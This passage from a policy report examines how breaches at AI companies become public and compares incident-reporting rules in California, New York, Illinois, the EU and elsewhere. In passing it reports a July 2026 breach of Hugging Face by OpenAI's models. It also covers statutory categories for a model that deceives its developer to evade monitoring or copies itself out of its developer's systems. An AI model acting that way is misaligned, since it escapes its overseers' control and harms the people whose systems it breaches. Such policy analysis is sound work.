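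Companies can receive leniency for disclosing a breach, at least from prosecutors. Uber hid a large breach in 2016, and new executives disclosed it a year later. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the company, citing among other things how promptly the new leadership had investigated and disclosed it. Disclosure didn't spare Uber every penalty, since it had already agreed in 2018 to pay $148 million to settle with the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Willkie's *California federal prosecutors announce settlement with Uber* (2022).

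It is less clear that investors give such credit. Amir and colleagues found that shares of companies that withheld attacks fell about 2.3 percentage points more over three days than the damage from the attack could explain, which looks like a penalty for hiding it. But this extra drop disappeared when they used a statistical method that corrects for companies choosing which attacks to withhold, so the shares may have fallen further simply because withheld attacks are worse.

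Disclosure can also protect other targets. Two days after Google's announcement, McAfee reported that the Aurora hackers had used a previously undisclosed flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. The German, Australian and French governments warned people about the browser. Microsoft had known about the flaw since September and was already preparing a fix. It sped up the work after the attacks became public and released the fix on 21 January, nine days after Google's post.

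The formula leaves out this benefit because it goes to other companies and their users. An AI company might still warn competitors that run similar systems, hoping they would do the same. It can alert them or a government agency in confidence. Schwarcz and colleagues note that a 2015 federal law allowed companies to share information with certain security organisations without losing legal privilege over it. A private warning can protect other developers almost as well as a public one, but it doesn't inform customers or the public.

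### The Uber conviction

Executives who decide to hide a breach may also face prosecution. According to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024), the case against Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017, was the first in which the US government brought criminal charges against a corporate official for the handling of a hack.

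The facts come from the Ninth Circuit's appeal decision, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). Uber had a data breach in 2014, and Sullivan testified in an investigation of the company's data security by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2016, during that investigation, hackers got into Uber's data in much the same way as in 2014, using login keys they found in the company's code. They downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

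Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research and didn't mention that they had downloaded anything. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had taken no data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

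A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony one knows someone else committed. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2025) reports in *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* that he was sentenced to three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal (*Order List*, 29 June 2026).

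Under the ruling, a company can't make a hack legal by authorising it afterwards. Sullivan argued that the agreement had turned the hackers into authorised researchers, so there was no felony left to conceal. The judges replied that the hackers needed permission when they entered the system. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that pays a thief to delete stolen weights and sign a contract calling the theft a security test.

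The case did not make silence in itself a crime, because the obstruction charge required a pending federal investigation that Sullivan knew about and intended to obstruct. Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the judge should have told the jurors they couldn't convict him merely for withholding information unless he had such a duty. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the duty was required. Uber itself admittedly had a duty to disclose the breach to the FTC, and the judges were sure the jury must have found that Sullivan caused Uber to violate that duty.

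Uber's silence was also unlawful from the start, because California's notification law covers names stored with driver's licence numbers. An AI company's security chief who stays silent after learning that someone has copied the company's research would be acting very differently from Sullivan if no agency were investigating, no personal data were involved, and the chief neither lied nor paid anyone to keep quiet.

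Misprision could still matter to such an executive, because it requires neither a pending investigation nor stolen personal data. Breaking into a company's computers and copying information can be a federal felony whether the information is driver's licences or model weights. On this charge, Sullivan disputed only whether the hack still counted as a felony and whether he knew it did, so the judges didn't have to decide when silence amounts to concealment. Saying nothing about stolen weights is probably safe under this ruling, but creating false paperwork about the theft is not.

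## OpenAI's undisclosed breach of 2023 and other early cases

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the design of the company's latest AI technology. Executives told staff at a meeting in San Francisco that April and informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times report, attributes the story to two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously. They said the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

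OpenAI did not deny any of this. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) confirmed that the company had told its board and employees in 2023 and said it had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue".

### OpenAI's reasons, tested against the law

According to The Star, executives kept the breach from the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

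The absence of customer data mattered legally because California's notification law covered only listed kinds of personal data in 2023, as it does now, and discussions of model design are not on the list. But the law also protects employees, so OpenAI had to rule out that the forum contained listed data about its staff, such as a password someone had pasted into a thread, before concluding that it owed no notice. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI checked.

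On the known facts, OpenAI's silence was probably lawful, since none of its other possible duties seems to have required disclosure either. If the GDPR covered any of the engineers who posted on the forum, OpenAI probably only had to record the breach in its own files. Its contracts with business customers probably didn't require notice, since none of their data got out. OpenAI had no listed shares, so it did not have to report to the stock market, and no law yet required AI developers to report security incidents of this kind.

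None of these duties depended on who the intruder was, so OpenAI could have stayed silent even if it had suspected a foreign spy.

OpenAI's belief that the intruder acted alone is hard to rely on when judging the danger. He could have had government ties that OpenAI didn't know about, and a private individual can sell what he has copied. The FBI can use court orders to get records from internet and email providers, which a company usually can't do without suing someone. Because OpenAI didn't call the FBI, no investigator with those powers checked whether it was right about the intruder.

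Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had her company's latest technology. Some OpenAI employees, however, feared that China or another adversary could steal AI technology that might later endanger US national security, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security.

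### A data bug in the same spring

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and by Friday had published a detailed explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

The cause was a flaw in redis-py, open-source software that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch stored user information. The servers shared a pool of connections, and each connection handled requests and answers in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. Usually this produced an error, but if the leftover answer was the type of data the next request expected, one user's information appeared on another user's screen. A change OpenAI made to its servers at 1 a.m. that Monday had caused many more cancellations.

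While investigating, OpenAI found that the same flaw might have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Other users could have seen their names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit cards. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached anyone else. It contacted the affected subscribers and apologised publicly.

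OpenAI disclosed the leak of user data within days but said nothing publicly about the research copied in the forum breach. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same company handled both incidents in the same spring and the main difference was the kind of data.

The law only partly explains that difference. California probably didn't require notice of either event, because the last four digits of a card, or an email address without a password, probably didn't meet its test. The GDPR was stricter about the bug. If it protected any of the affected subscribers, OpenAI had to tell a regulator unless the bug was unlikely to put them at risk. OpenAI's post describes notices to users but doesn't mention any report to a regulator.

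Users had also seen the bug and posted screenshots of other people's chat titles on Reddit before OpenAI published its full account, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*. OpenAI also had to explain why a very popular service had gone down for hours, so it could not have kept the whole matter quiet. The payment details are better evidence that the type of data mattered, because OpenAI found that part of the problem through its own investigation and announced it anyway. It still took some risk by waiting, since the flaw had sent some subscribers' confirmation emails to strangers, any of whom could have complained.

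### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The first public hint of an undisclosed breach came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025).

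Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in a podcast interview with Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers. A few weeks later, what he called a major security incident prompted him to send it to a couple of board members. He said that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

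He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a sensitive detail. He considered this normal practice at OpenAI. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him instead of warning him again because of the earlier warning over the memo.

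OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) includes a longer version of her statement, which says that he mischaracterised OpenAI's security and "notably this incident", and that the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

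The two sides may not be talking about the same incident. The one Aschenbrenner described happened while he was working at OpenAI, a few weeks after he wrote his memo. If Bourgeois is right that the company had dealt with the forum breach before he arrived, he must have meant a second serious incident, which OpenAI has not publicly identified. The Times took him to be alluding to the forum breach. If so, either he or Bourgeois has the order of events wrong. A footnote to the interview transcript says only that an item it once linked to was not the incident he meant. It is unclear from the public evidence which incident he meant or why OpenAI fired him.

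Former employees can also have a financial reason to keep quiet. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars, but that he had refused to sign the agreement that came with it. He said that someone who had signed quite possibly could not have given the same interview, though he wasn't sure. Lawmakers later wrote whistleblower protections for employees of AI developers.

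### Google's secrets and the Ding indictment

Linwei Ding's thefts from Google became public in March 2024 through a criminal case. Google had hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade Secrets*, he began copying files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for nearly a year.

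Google had software to stop confidential files from leaving its network. Prosecutors said Ding got around it by pasting the files' contents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. By December 2023, Ding was running his own AI company in China. While he was there that month, he allegedly let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

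Trade secret law did not require Google to tell anyone. Google has said it cooperated with law enforcement, and once prosecutors had a case, the company no longer controlled the publicity. FBI agents arrested Ding on 6 March 2024, and Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the charges that afternoon at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco. The Wire China reports that the Justice Department made sure the case got as much attention as possible.

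The case also produced far more detail than a breach notice would have. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files. Prosecutors later alleged that Ding uploaded over 1,200 documents, with more than 14,000 pages and 105 trade secrets. The evidence at trial showed that he stole more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.

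In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI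 trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

Ding's theft went on for a long time, which is a little worrying if his methods were unsophisticated. A more careful insider might have left prosecutors without a case, and the public would then have learned of the theft only if Google chose to disclose it.

### Hugging Face's notice of May 2024

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. Its Spaces platform lets them publish demonstrations and small applications, many of which need keys to use other online services. These keys work like passwords for software. Users can store them on the platform, which calls them "secrets".

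On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had reached some of these keys. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that the company had noticed the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face had already cancelled the exposed keys to its own services and emailed their holders. It also reported the breach to law enforcement and data protection authorities, according to BTW Media. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* notes that the company didn't say how many people were affected.

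Hugging Face had a practical reason to disclose its breach quickly. It could cancel keys to its own services, but only users could replace their keys to other companies' services. Cancelling keys without explanation would also have broken some users' software, and they would have asked why. OpenAI was under no such pressure after the forum breach, because customers could not have done anything to protect the copied research.

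### Why two cases took days and two took more than a year

| Case | What got out | How it became public | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data bug | Chat titles, names, partial card details | Users' screenshots, then a company post | 4 days from the outage to the full account |
| Hugging Face Spaces | Possibly users' keys | Company post | Less than a week from detection |
| OpenAI's forum | Discussions of AI design | Two people spoke to a newspaper | About 15 months from the staff meeting |
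| Ding's thefts from Google | Chip and supercomputer designs | Indictment | More than 21 months from the first upload |

The lags start from different points, so the table shows only a rough order. Even so, the order would be nearly reversed if the companies had disclosed their most valuable losses first. Nobody has published an estimate of what the forum discussions were worth, but a competitor would surely have valued those, or the plans for Google's AI supercomputers, more than the last four digits of customers' credit card numbers.

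The type of data involved and how the breach was discovered predicted publicity better than the data's value did. These two factors are hard to separate because users are more likely to notice a breach when their own data leaks, but either one alone seems enough to make a breach public. Hugging Face apparently detected the intrusion itself and announced it within days because users' keys were at risk. Ding took no user data, but his thefts became public because prosecutors charged him. The forum breach involved neither user data nor a police investigation, so it stayed secret until insiders disclosed it.

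The target's value may still have affected how much attention a case received after it became public. Prosecutors had a reason to publicise the theft of advanced AI technology, and a newspaper was more likely to pursue a breach at the maker of ChatGPT than one at a little-known startup.

Four cases are too few to show how strong these patterns are, especially since all four eventually became public. If a company didn't tell the police about a theft of research and no employee told a reporter, the theft would not be in the table.

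## Reporting duties written for AI developers, 2023 to 2026

About six months after OpenAI's executives told their staff about the forum breach, the US government created its first reporting duty specifically for developers of powerful AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training the largest models to give the federal government ongoing reports, including on who owned and possessed each model's weights and what physical and digital security protected them.

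The order applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The law firm McDermott's briefing *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois, California and New York later chose the same threshold.

Companies had to describe how they protected their weights, but the order set no deadline for reporting a theft. A company that knew of one might have had to mention it when it next reported who possessed the weights, though the order did not spell this out. The order also did not require anyone to publish the reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. States introduced the next reporting duties.

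### Three state laws with one definition

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

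All three laws require developers of models above the 10^26 threshold to report any "critical safety incident". The definition is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian statute, in the text of the RAISE amendment from the New York State Senate, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has four categories:

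1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

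A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

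### A theft of weights that injures nobody

Only the first category mentions weights, and it applies only if someone dies or is injured. Suppose that in February 2027 a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a developer's best model, and the developer finds out the next day. Neither the first category nor the third applies, because nobody has been hurt.

The second category comes closer, because the loss might exceed $1 billion and all three laws count intangible property. But it covers only harmful acts by a model, and here a person copied a file. It might apply if the model had copied itself out of the company's systems, which looks a lot like evading its developer's control. The fourth category doesn't apply because the model deceived nobody. The developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft to any of the three states.

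The first category could apply if the thieves later used the model in an attack that injured people. But the developer would have to learn that the attackers had used its model and then accept that the theft had resulted in the injuries, and by then a report would be too late to help anyone prepare for the attack.

None of the categories covers source code or research secrets, so a company would not have to report another breach like the one at OpenAI in 2023 either.

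Legislators in California and New York had earlier approved wider definitions. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report theft of model weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar provision, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with the definition California had enacted.

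A narrow definition spares officials many minor reports, and a death or injury is easier to establish than an increase in risk. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a definition defeats the purpose of reporting. Governments and the public will usually hear about an incident that kills people or does enormous damage anyway, so a reporting law adds most when it covers events that haven't yet hurt anyone. They want theft of a model to be reportable even if it causes no harm.

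Their argument is persuasive for model weights in particular. A developer is unlikely to discover thefts often enough to overwhelm an office with reports, and the reports are short. The fourth category also shows that legislators were willing to require a report before anyone is hurt, at least when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

California officials decided that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the state's definition of a reportable incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

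### Deadlines and contents

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Hochul wanted the same deadline for New York, but legislators insisted on 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also requires developers to report within 72 hours, to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

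The three laws also count their deadlines from different points. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which a company could take to mean when it is sure. If a developer finds strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 1 April, it must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, but it could argue that its California report is not due until 16 April.

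If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The developer's report can be very brief. In California and New York, it covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Illinois requires only the first three. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

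Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how the company detected the breach and how quickly it warned the people affected. The laws also do not require the report to say when the company discovered the breach, so officials may find it as hard as readers of California's list of breach notices do to tell whether a company was slow to detect a breach or slow to report it.

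A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones that train sufficiently powerful models must also report.

These amounts are tiny next to the $700 million that publicly announcing a breach cost shareholders in the earlier example. A developer that reports to a state office in confidence avoids most of that loss, so a small fine may be enough to make companies comply, as long as they trust the office to keep the report secret.

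### What the states keep secret

All three states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws, so a journalist who asks for one has no right to see it. In AGORA's copy of California's statute, the legislature justifies the exemption by finding that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider risks such as those to trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity. CalMatters (2025) notes that lawmakers may receive reports with trade secrets redacted.

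Each state will instead produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's first report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. The reports go to the governor and legislators and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

Even if a yearly report is made public, readers may learn little from it. Very few companies train models of this size, so a description detailed enough to be useful could easily identify the developer. To meet the anonymity requirement, officials may have to publish only the number of incidents in each category. A reader could learn that two models had deceived their developers during the year, but not which models or whether anyone had fixed the problem.

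A breach that a company reports only to officials is still withheld from everyone else. The company may also find it easier to stay silent publicly, because it can tell its board that it has informed the authorities.

Other parts of the laws could indirectly reveal something about a theft of weights. Large developers in all three states must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that promised in its framework to announce any theft of weights would therefore risk a penalty if it didn't announce one. But the laws don't require that promise, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against making it.

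The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that knew a foreign government had its weights would have to be careful about praising its own security, but it could still say nothing.

Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's framework requirements, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. If a thief got in because the company had ignored its own security framework, the report might mention the lapse, although the company could redact details to protect its cybersecurity.

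New York's new office can also adopt rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. It could therefore make the system more open without new legislation, though a rule forcing companies to publish reports might conflict with the exemption from public-records requests.

### Protection for employees who report

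California and Illinois also protect employees who speak up, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

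A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a fellow covered employee with the power to investigate. In Illinois, the employee can also report to the state's emergency management agency. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent these disclosures, and a large developer must also provide a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. In California, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

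*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of protected employees. An engineer who trains models, or an assistant who sees an email about a theft, might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still applies to them, but it mainly protects people who report violations, and a company that keeps quiet about stolen model weights may not be breaking the law.

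SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes access to or theft of weights that results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. A security engineer whose job is to protect the weights is therefore probably covered. To be protected, though, the engineer would still need to believe that a theft had created a catastrophic danger or that the company had broken the law. The broader definition does not change what the company has to report.

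These provisions do not protect employees in either state for talking to a journalist, so they would not help the two people who told The New York Times about OpenAI's forum breach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says he sent board members a memo about weak security, might have a better claim, since directors probably count as people with authority over an employee. He would still have to show that his job involved managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that he had reason to believe the weak security posed a catastrophic danger.

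### Stolen weights under EU rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on the providers of a larger group of models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

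The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under that definition alone, a company could argue that it did not have to report a theft of weights that caused no apparent harm, much as it could in California.

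The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, closes most of this gap. Independent experts wrote it to show companies how they can comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, even if nobody is injured. The Code expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

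Signatories to the Code have five days to report a cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, after becoming aware that their model was involved. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. They must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. Reports under the Code must also include much more detail than the American laws require, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause.

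In the February 2027 example, a developer that had signed the Code and offered the stolen model in Europe would thus have five days to tell the AI Office, but would not have to report to any of the three American states. Its duty is less clear if the thieves took a model before its release, since the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. The developer would also have to judge whether the breach was "serious". It would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best model was not serious, but could make that argument much more easily about a theft of source code or research notes.

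Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting duties. Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still applies to Meta, but without the Code's explicit commitment on weights, the company has more freedom to argue about what counts as a serious incident.

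Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first failure to report in California.

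The European and Californian systems have already produced different results. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, which California did not require it to report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. GovAI also criticises the European system for not requiring an independent outside investigation after an incident.

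The public may learn no more from the European system than from the American ones. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires anyone to publish incident reports, and Article 78 of the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the same article lets European authorities share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. A US agency could therefore learn from European authorities about a theft that no state law had required an American company to report.

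### Other reports to governments

Some AI companies also have reporting duties under laws that are not specific to AI. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires organisations in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, a substantial loss of confidentiality would count as such an incident, even if it involved no personal data or injury. Information technology is one of the covered sectors, so a large AI developer would probably have to file a report if an intruder copied its model weights.

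But companies do not have to report under CIRCIA until CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the rule to May 2026. Reports would be exempt from federal public-records requests, and CISA would publish only anonymised observations based on them.

A standard clause in Pentagon contracts already requires defence contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours if they affect protected defence information or the systems that hold it. An AI company with such a contract might have to report a breach of those systems, but a theft from a separate research network could fall outside the clause. The reports go to the Pentagon, which limits who else may see them.

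China's deadlines are shorter still. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, ordinary network operators have four hours to report an incident to the authorities if it is serious enough, and operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour. An incident can qualify if it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct economic losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. It isn't obvious that the theft of model weights would count as a direct economic loss, since the developer still has a copy, but a company with four hours to decide may prefer to report.

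### Efforts to widen the American rules

American officials and companies began to reconsider the narrow rules in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) recommended that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, Governor Newsom's administration proposed expanded incident reporting and powers to shut down dangerous models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are recommendations, and the definition of a critical safety incident has not changed.

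In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. Three federal agencies separately published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

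A federal process could replace state incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois let a developer satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved as at least roughly equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California's Office of Emergency Services might stop receiving reports from developers that chose the federal standard.

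### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident; for weights, only with death or injury | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from records requests; anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports exempt; anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
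| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Reports exempt; anonymised yearly report by 2029 |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incident; for signatories, includes theft of weights without injury | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No duty to publish |
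| US, CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident in a critical sector | 72 hours, once the final rule applies | CISA | Reports exempt; anonymised observations |
| US defence contracts | Cyber incident affecting protected defence information or its systems | 72 hours from discovery | Pentagon | No duty to publish |
| China, 2025 measures | Incident above set levels of harm | 4 hours for ordinary operators, 1 hour for critical ones | Cyberspace and other authorities | No duty to publish |

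Only the EU's Code expressly makes a theft of weights reportable when nobody has been hurt. The last three entries might cover such a theft through their general wording. None of the seven requires a company to tell the public about a particular breach, and GovAI found that people had learned of recent AI incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies themselves and their victims. A developer with shares listed in the US also has to consider Item 1.05, which leads to a public filing.

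## How breaches came to light between January 2025 and June 2026

Eight well-documented breaches at AI companies and their suppliers became public in these eighteen months. Outsiders revealed five, and OpenAI announced the other three, including a confirmed intrusion into its own systems.

| Became public | Breach | First revealed by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | DeepSeek left a database of users' chats open to the internet | Security researchers |
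| 26 November 2025 | An attacker copied data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, a supplier | OpenAI |
| 26 March 2026 | Anthropic left thousands of unpublished files open to the internet | A journalist |
| About 30 March 2026 | Attackers copied data from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers | The thieves |
| 10 April 2026 | A poisoned software tool put one of OpenAI's security certificates at risk | OpenAI |
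| 21 April 2026 | Outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model | Journalists |
| 12 May 2026 | Attackers tampered with software that Mistral distributes | A security firm |
| 13 May 2026 | Attackers reached some of OpenAI's internal source code | OpenAI |

### Security researchers

In January 2025, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, the cloud security firm Wiz examined its security. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's services. The researchers listed the contents, avoided more intrusive searches, and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz then published its findings, on 29 January according to Communications of the ACM. Wiz's post includes no statement from DeepSeek.

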